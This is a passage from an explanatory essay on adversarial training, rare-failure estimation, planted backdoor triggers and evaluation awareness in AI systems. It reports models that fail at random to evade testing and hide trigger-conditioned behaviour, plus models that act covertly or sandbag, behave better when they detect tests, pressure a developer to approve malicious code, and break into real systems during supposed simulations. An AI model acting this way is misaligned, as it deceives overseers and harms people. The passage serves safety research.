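$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million test steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next 10,000 steps and about 50 per cent over the next million. A clean test is reassuring only if it was much longer than the use that follows, but tests of widely used systems are usually much shorter.

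The uniform prior is pessimistic because it initially treats a model that fails on most steps as being as likely as one that hardly ever fails. But a calculation without a prior is not very reassuring either. A model that fails on average three times per million steps has a 5 per cent chance of passing a million-step test, so passing rules out only failure rates above three per million, with 95 per cent confidence.

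The risk of disaster is lower if the system can survive one failure. Hubinger found numerically that if a disaster takes d failures, its risk is roughly the single-failure risk raised to the power d. If the failures must also be consecutive, the risk is smaller again by a factor of about m to the power d − 1. The table applies the uniform prior to a million clean test steps.

| Steps in use | At least one failure | At least two | Two in a row |
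|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million | 50% | 25% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

All these figures assume that the steps are independent. The last column depends most on this assumption, but real failures tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a web form will probably misread it again when it retries. The figures also assume that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test inputs, with no difference that the model could detect. This is hard to arrange if the model checks for such differences.

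A model disposed to misbehave can exploit the difference in length between testing and use by failing at random, even if it cannot tell the two apart. Suppose it behaves well at each step with probability p. Its chance of passing n tests and then failing at least once in m steps of use is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which is highest when pᵐ = n/(m + n). At that value, a model that passes the tests fails in use with probability m/(m + n), almost exactly the figure above. The risk could be worse if the model is more likely to fail on the inputs where failure does most harm.

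Hubinger distinguishes testing from use by whether people can recover from a failure. Closely supervised early use could therefore count towards n, as long as people can undo any failure.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried to reach a very low failure rate on a task without a formal definition of failure. Christiano had proposed the project. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth without introducing or worsening a physical injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. People can usually recognise an injury in a text, but nobody had a program that could do so reliably.

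The team left the language model as it was and trained a separate classifier, with 304 million parameters, to score each proposed sentence for injury. The system kept drawing sentences until one scored below a threshold. The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples, about a tenth of which contained injuries. The team then added examples from three kinds of attacker in turn:

- Unaided contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5 per cent. They produced 1,492 training examples.
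- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, and the team kept 12,514 versions that the classifier still accepted.
- Contractors with tools edited passages that already contained an injury. The interface highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. This produced 4,904 examples.

Each new example replaced an ordinary one, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data. People labelled every example, including the paraphrases, because some attacks that lowered the classifier's injury score also removed the injury from the text.

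For the finished system, the team lowered the threshold to about 0.2 per cent, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. The classifier then rejected more than half of the sentences the language model proposed.

To measure the failure rate on ordinary text, the team collected 100,033 unfiltered completions, found 2,447 injuries among them and checked which ones the classifier missed. The team weighted each prompt by the inverse of its acceptance rate, so a prompt for which the classifier accepts one sentence in twenty counts twenty times. A plain count of misses would have been misleading because, when most continuations of a prompt involve an injury, the system has to draw many sentences before it accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

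The table compares the baseline with the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the attack times come from the final version of Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

| Measure | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in filtered ordinary text | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
| Minutes to find a failure with tools | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
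| Minutes to find a failure without tools | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Raters' preference over unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Filtering with the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, lowered the rate of injuries from 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. With adversarial training, the rate was 0.002 per cent, but the difference is well within the margin of error, since each classifier missed just two of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this margin, though wide, is probably too narrow, because the sample may have missed a few failures with large weights.

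The team would have needed roughly six million labelled outputs from each system to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a real drop of this size. Labelling them would have cost about $2 million per system, at the project's rate of about $10,000 for 30,000 labels.

After adversarial training, contractors with tools took twice as long to find failures. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had fooled earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that training introduced few of its remaining weaknesses. But both timed attacks closely resembled attacks used in training, so the doubling is weak evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack.

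In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host, Filan, why the team measured both failure rate and attack time. A deceptive system might fail at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it, and the team measured the ordinary failure rate to address this. The system might instead fail only on inputs unlike those in testing, so the team also used attack time to measure how hard it is to find a failure deliberately.

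### Why the first account was too positive

The team hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. It later acknowledged falling well short of that goal and said its first announcement had been too positive. Failures still turned up in random samples, and attackers could find some blatant ones. Using the tools, one researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character dies instantly and gruesomely. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, which was below its threshold.

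The early claims about the tools were also too strong. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the main tool and one every three and a half hours without it. The announcement also estimated that finding a failure cost about $8 with the tools and $10,000 by random sampling. A reader objected that the fair comparison was with people who search deliberately but have no tools. The follow-up experiment made that comparison and found a smaller advantage. Finding a failure took 13 minutes with the tools and 20 without them on the baseline classifier, and 26 minutes with them and 44 without on the final one. The team guessed that the tools would help more with blatant failures, but did not measure this.

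The training data was part of the problem. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died in the past, and few blatant injuries in unusual wording. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. Much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise those tricks.

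The classifier had not learned the tool-assisted training examples well, either. Even at an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it accepted more than 99 per cent of a separate set of such examples, most of which contained injuries. The team thought a larger model would have learned more from so few examples. Given these choices, the team did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails.

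Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and regretted that the team had defined injury so broadly that many of the recorded failures were ambiguous. He recommended testing against a narrow definition of catastrophe and training against a wider one to leave a safety margin. He also wanted tasks in which a system can fail only by doing something skilful. A small classifier that misunderstands a sentence fails in Christiano's benign sense, and a more capable one may not make the same mistake.

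### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

With a hundred thousand labels, Redwood could barely measure a failure rate of 3 in 100,000. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, a problem they called low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given the model and an exact description of how its inputs are generated, even when random sampling would almost never produce an example.

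Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, used transformers with one, two and four layers, which were small enough for them to check the estimates. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions to find the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10 million, that many random inputs have less than a 1 per cent chance of including even one example.

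One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws extra samples of the inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for the excess. Suppose a certain phrase triggers the output and normally appears in one input in a million. If it appears in one sampled input in ten, it is 100,000 times too common, so the estimator counts each occurrence as 1/100,000 of an example. A sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about 100 occurrences, which count as 0.001 of an example in total. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in a million.

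The other group, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the model's output and splits each into a first part pointing towards the target token and a second part containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 activations this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the original inputs did. The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

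Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation and that both beat random sampling. However, before scoring the methods, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real test. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates. They found that importance sampling often produced no examples of the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero, which a safety tester could easily take to mean that a failure won't happen.

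Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of typical activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the top prediction. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, replaces them with copies of the others, and moves the copies around at random without letting their scores fall below the cut-off. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

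$$P(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k} P\big(s\ge L_k\,\big|\,s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

where s is the score, the L values are the successive cut-offs, and the target token wins once s reaches zero. If a tenth of the activations survive each stage, seven stages are enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10 million.

The best method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. When they counted about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer overestimates, but an estimator that assigns a high risk to every model can't help anyone choose between them.

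The staged method draws activations from a fitted distribution that may not match the real one, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its severe underestimates to this mismatch. All these tests are also limited to single tokens in very small models, whereas a real catastrophe would usually involve a long series of actions.

### Using the estimate as a training loss

A trainer who can estimate the probability of failure can also lower it by gradient descent. The Alignment Research Center's method with bell-shaped distributions of inputs does this. More generally, the adversary can supply any process D for generating inputs. If M is the model and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic action, the loss is an estimate of

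$$P_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big)$$

Wu and Hilton point out that this generalises adversarial training, which is the case where D always produces the same input.

The benefit depends on how the estimator works. If the trainer randomly samples 1,000 inputs per training step and the model fails on one input in 10 million, only about one step in 10,000 will include a failure. Importance sampling helps if it finds failures, but like any partial search, it can miss them. An estimate calculated from the model's internals could provide a gradient at every step, even if nobody had ever seen the model fail.

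The Alignment Research Center gives an example of such a calculation. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and a separate feature inside the model controls each one. If each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimate is 1/100 to the power 20, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. The calculation assumes that the features are independent. If a single condition activates all 20, the true probability is 1 in 100. Training on the estimate could make such errors worse, because gradient descent can lower the loss by making the features look independent when they are not.

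In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) still considered methods that examine a model's internals more promising than black-box methods. There has since been some progress. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, describes a way to calculate the average output of simple networks with very wide layers and random weights. It needs far less computing power than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The paper suggests that the approach could eventually make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss, but a trained network's weights are no longer random.

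### Rare replies to a single prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most likely token, so the only randomness was in the input. Deployed language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt they refuse 9,999 times may get a harmful reply the next time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful replies. They push a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, sample replies from the copy, and weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. A stronger push produces more harmful replies, but it can also make them so unlike the original model's that the estimate becomes unreliable.

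Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 500 such samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The copies with an optimised push gave the closest estimates on every model they tested. But a check against 10,000 samples is of little use for probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, where developers most need another method.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of using an altered copy. They pause sampling regularly to shift computation towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. On safety-related tasks with both small and large models, this made the estimates more efficient and reliable.

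### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts may want to forecast failures on the next hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, does this by estimating each tested prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both got refusals may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and the forecast uses that difference.

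The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants c and k. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 4 in 10,000. In practice, the researchers fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set.

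The researchers tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had developed them.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Larger samples improved the forecasts. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

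Many small risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent. Jones and colleagues estimate this combined risk from the measured probabilities and the forecast for the riskiest prompts.

Because the forecast depends on ten values, an unusual sample can distort it. To save computing power, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, but a model can give dangerous help in many other words. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model. If a failure depends on a cue unlike anything in the test prompts, their elicitation probabilities may not reveal it.

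### Reporting the results

A developer can report what remains after adversarial training as follows, with the same measurements for the model before training:

1. **Ordinary failure rate.** Run the complete system, including any filters, on inputs like those it will meet in use. Give the number of inputs, the number of failures and a 95 per cent confidence interval. If n independent inputs produce no failures, the upper end of the interval is about 3/n. Report any estimate or forecast of rarer failures separately, with its assumptions.
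2. **Time to first failure.** Record how long attackers take to find a failure, both with and without tools, and how serious the failure is. Include attackers who gave up, along with the time they spent.
3. **Held-out attacks.** Use at least one kind of attack that played no part in training or in choosing settings. Include a search that does not rely on the model's gradients, in case of gradient masking.
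4. **Clean performance.** Measure performance on several ordinary tasks and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Use the same threshold as for the other measurements, because a stricter one can lower the failure rate without any adversarial training.

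## Training against failures that wait for a condition

Random sampling, timed attacks and forecasts all rely on inputs that testers can produce. A model could pass every such test and still be dangerous if it misbehaves only on inputs that nobody can produce yet.

### Christiano's RSA-2048 example

Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published for a factoring contest, and nobody is known to have found its factors.

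The example works because multiplying is much easier than factoring. One multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding a factor of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions. If the product has 617 digits, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but no publicly known method can feasibly find the factors.

An adversary could therefore understand this model completely and still be unable to make it fail, because it would not know which digits to write. The model's gradients would not help either. An exact check rejects a guess with one wrong digit in the same way as a wild guess, so projected gradient descent has no gradient to follow toward the right digits.

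Estimating the probability of failure, as Wu and Hilton do for rare outputs, runs into a similar problem. If both factors have 1,024 binary digits, there are about 10^305 primes to choose from, so even a perfect estimator would return a probability near 10^−305 for test inputs that contain random guesses. Training to lower that probability would achieve nothing. The relevant probability is that somebody factors the number and publishes the result. The factors would then appear in articles and emails, and every copy of the model that received them as input would change its behaviour at about the same time.

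### Conditions that are easier to check than to create

Hubinger generalised the example to any condition, cryptographic or not, that is easier for a model to check than for an adversary to satisfy with a constructed input. One of his examples was a model that waits for the year 2030. The date is a convenient cue because it naturally differs between training and later use.

How hard a date is to fake depends on what the model checks. An adversary can type "2030" into a prompt, but it would have much more trouble inventing several years of news, prices and software updates consistent enough to convince a model that looks for contradictions.

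Sometimes nobody knows whether any input meets the condition. Hubinger's example in 2019 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which now exists. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the help of the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct in a joint declaration, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

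Seven years after Hubinger wrote, a trainer can put the proof into an ordinary training example, but that is too late for any model already in use. The proof is also 17 million lines long, so a model would have trouble checking it during a conversation and might rely on news reports instead. An adversary could have forged such reports at any time, so a model that relied on them would have been much easier to catch.

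A reader of Christiano's example suggested using as a trigger a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. SHA-512 turns any text into 512 binary digits that look random. Researchers strongly expect that some text gives all zeros, but nobody has proved it, and finding one by trial and error would take about 10^154 attempts. A model with this trigger would almost certainly never misbehave, but a developer would still want to know about the trigger, because whatever produced it might also have produced others.

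### How the relaxations handle a hidden switch

A small example shows why training on real inputs leaves such a switch in place. Suppose one unit in a model outputs s = 1 when it has verified the factors of RSA-2048, and s = 0 otherwise. The model's score for a harmful action is

$$4s-3$$

and it takes the action when the score is positive. On every input that the adversary can write, s is 0 and the score is −3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight 4 is proportional to s, so it is exactly zero. Unless the trainer also penalises large weights, gradient descent will never change that weight, however many inputs the adversary tries.

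Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs activations instead of inputs, can set s directly. Suppose the loss is log(1 + e^score), the step size is 1, and the −3 stays fixed. If the adversary can raise s to 1, the score becomes 1 and the model takes the harmful action. The first update lowers the weight from 4 to 3.27, and the second to 2.70. The score is then negative even when s is 1, so the real factors would no longer trigger the action.

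If the adversary can raise s only to 0.5, the score reaches −1 and the harmful action never appears in training. But the gradient is no longer zero, and nine updates bring the weight below 3. This is one reason to hope that small perturbations can protect a model against triggers they are too weak to reproduce.

In a real network, the adversary has no information about which activation is the switch. It searches for any change that makes the harmful output more likely, and it may find one that acts later in the computation. Training would then make the model resist that change but leave the switch intact. A harmless model may also need some of the same machinery. To predict what a hostile opponent will do, for instance, a model has to represent hostile plans, and an adversary could push it into acting on them. Training against this might damage the model's ability to make such predictions.

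A provable bound must account for the switch if the allowed set includes inputs that contain the factors. Interval arithmetic would give s a range from 0 to 1 and the score a maximum of 1, without anyone having to find the factors. But nobody can yet compute useful bounds for a large language model over all the text it might read.

If the adversary can describe an input instead of producing it, it only has to write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer does not need the factors either, but it has to discover that the model checks for them. It might notice that the model multiplies pairs of large numbers in its input and compares each result with a stored 617-digit number. If the model did the same calculation in a scrambled form, recognising it could take a huge amount of computation, because there is no efficient general way to tell whether two circuits compute the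 same function.

The overseer also has to judge how likely the condition is, and here a penalty that multiplies probabilities for a single input can be misleading. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody publishes the factors while the model is in use, that one input in a million would then contain them, and that the model would misbehave on 90 per cent of those. The penalty is

$$0.1\times 10^{-6}\times 0.9 = 9\times 10^{-8}$$

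per input, or an average of 90 failures in a billion inputs. But the failures would not arrive at that average rate. In nine cases out of ten there would be none, and in the tenth there would be about 900, perhaps within days of each other. A trainer who cares about many copies failing together would have to include that in the estimate of harm.

### Experiments with planted triggers

No language model is known to misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, so researchers plant simpler triggers in models and try to remove the resulting behavior without using the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five models from another team, each of which gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular keyword.

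The researchers trained as if they did not know the keywords and had only a vague idea of the hidden behaviour. They used a public collection of harmful and harmless replies rather than samples of what the models wrote when triggered. They trained one set of models with only direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better one relatively more likely. For the other set, an adversary perturbed the activations in four layers to make the model prefer the harmful reply, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the harmless one under that perturbation.

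A separate model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores for four of the triggers.

| Trigger | Original model, trigger present | DPO, trigger present | DPO with LAT, trigger present | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
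| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped with three of these triggers but left all four scores below zero. On the fifth model, it made the trigger's effect stronger. Adding LAT raised every score in the table by at least four points and lowered results on a general knowledge exam by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

In a second set of runs, Sheshadri and colleagues added rough guesses at the keywords, as if a team of testers had partly reconstructed them. The guesses raised the LAT scores by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. Without LAT, they helped noticeably with only two of the four triggers in the table. On the fifth model, DPO with the guesses scored −12.7 without LAT and 2.4 with it.

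Sheshadri and colleagues' results don't fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that hide a harmful behaviour until they see a cue. The last two columns of the table show that each trigger still made the replies less safe after LAT. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the difference was almost four points, so the training had weakened that trigger without removing it.

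Casper and colleagues had less consistent results with untargeted LAT, in which the adversary only tries to make the desired output less likely. They trained an image classifier to respond to eight triggers, of which four were small patches added to pictures and four were ordinary features already present in some pictures. Further training on clean pictures weakened the effect of the patches much more with LAT than with adversarial changes to the pixels. LAT's improvement in the area under the curve of best tradeoffs was 68 per cent greater. For the natural features, which are arguably closer to what a model would meet in use, LAT's improvement was only 1.5 per cent greater.

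For text, the team planted eight keywords in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which made the model print a nonsensical string. They then trained it on desirable text from one of two collections. LAT removed the triggers better than perturbing the embeddings did with one collection but worse with the other, although the triggers were identical. A developer who did not know the triggers could not have told which method was working.

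Some runs made a trigger more effective than before. This happened with LAT, with perturbed embeddings and even with random changes to the activations, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Hubinger and others had reported something similar in 2024. They had trained a model to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and adversarial training sometimes strengthened that behaviour. They attributed this to the model learning to recognise its trigger more precisely. If the adversary finds only approximations of the trigger, the loss can fall because the model stops responding to them, even though it still responds to the real trigger.

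The two LAT papers are hard to compare directly. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their adversary information about what the hidden behaviour looked like, which may explain much of their success. But they also used different models, triggers and methods of planting those triggers.

### Why a planted trigger is an imperfect stand-in

A keyword trigger is a learned association between a cue and a type of reply. A deceptive strategy would presumably come from a model's goal and its understanding of its situation. A model with such a strategy could respond to cues it had never seen before if it inferred from them that nobody was checking, so removing one association would not remove the strategy.

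The association also has no other use, so gradient descent can weaken it with little effect on the rest of the model. But a model that infers whether it is in training may rely on knowledge it also uses to keep track of dates, judge the reliability of a web page or do arithmetic. Training that damaged this knowledge would also reduce clean performance, so gradient descent would counteract the damage.

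In other ways, planted triggers may be harder to remove than natural ones, because the experimenters deliberately trained them in with many examples. A strategy that arises by accident might be weak or inconsistent at first. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

Sheshadri and colleagues also knew the triggers, so after training they could enter each one and measure how strongly the model still responded. A developer could run the same training on a model that fails only when given the factors of RSA-2048, but couldn't enter the trigger afterwards to check the result, because those factors aren't publicly known.

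### When the condition is the absence of a test

Some models may not need a puzzle, because they can detect signs of a test. This condition is also easier to check than to create, since a single mistake in the testers' imitation of real use can reveal the test. Adversarial training is especially vulnerable because strange suffixes and implausible emergencies can show that an adversary wrote the input. A model that behaved well only when an input looked artificial could achieve a low loss.

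A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Hubinger's formula for the chance of at least one failure, m/(m + n + 1), assumes that the n test steps and the m steps of later use are alike. Suppose a model passes a million test steps, but it recognised 96 per cent of them as tests and would have behaved well on those regardless of how it behaves in use. Only the other 40,000 steps are evidence of its behaviour in use, so the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 steps is 20 per cent rather than 1 per cent. If the model recognised every test, the record would provide no evidence of how it behaves in use.

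In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, faced this problem when training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Like adversarial training, this was meant to remove a behaviour that might appear only in certain situations, but it was not adversarial training in the strict sense because no adversary searched for the worst case.

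The training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in tests unlike those it was trained on. It also stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted, although further attacks still elicited misbehaviour.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that believing this made the models act covertly less often, and that not believing it made them do so more often. They therefore could not rule out that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement. To account for all of it, o3 would have had to recognise a test and hold back in about 97 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise have acted covertly. That seems unlikely, so the training probably did some good, but the true reduction in covert actions could be much smaller than the measured one.

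### Recognition in more recent models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. The article adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

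A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without behaving differently. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure something closer to a change in behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activations, and a judge scored each transcript on whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

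But the figure does not show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the tests. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection seems right, because the rate of recognition matters only if behaviour depends on recognition. Suppose a model recognises 96 per cent of tests. If it misbehaves 2 per cent of the time whether or not it recognises them, the tests give the correct rate. If it misbehaves 0.1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 2 per cent when it doesn't, the measured rate is about 0.18 per cent, less than a tenth of the rate in real use.

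Without such a comparison, even an apparent success is hard to interpret. During one of AISI's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either could produce the same test results, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

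Developers also have to allow for the possibility that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its 2026 risk report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it seem safer to release than it is.

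A model can behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that evaluators had told them were simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three the company first counted. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, but found no others as serious. Recognising a test can therefore make a model's results look too good or too bad, and training a model to behave well only when the stakes seem real would leave it dangerous whenever it misjudged them.

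The most direct remedy is to make tests more like real use. Anthropic now builds some of its test scenarios from real internal transcripts. Testers have also created simulated coding sessions that four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably distinguish from real ones. Later models may be able to tell the difference, and a model may notice a cue without mentioning it when asked.

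Redwood Research suggests also measuring how well a model can evade detection, including how well it notices evaluations and controls what its written reasoning reveals. If a model is poor at all of this, finding no failures in testing is fairly strong evidence that it has no hidden ones, because the tests would probably have exposed them. The same result is much weaker evidence when the model is good at evading detection, even after adversarial training on inputs that it can recognise as tests.
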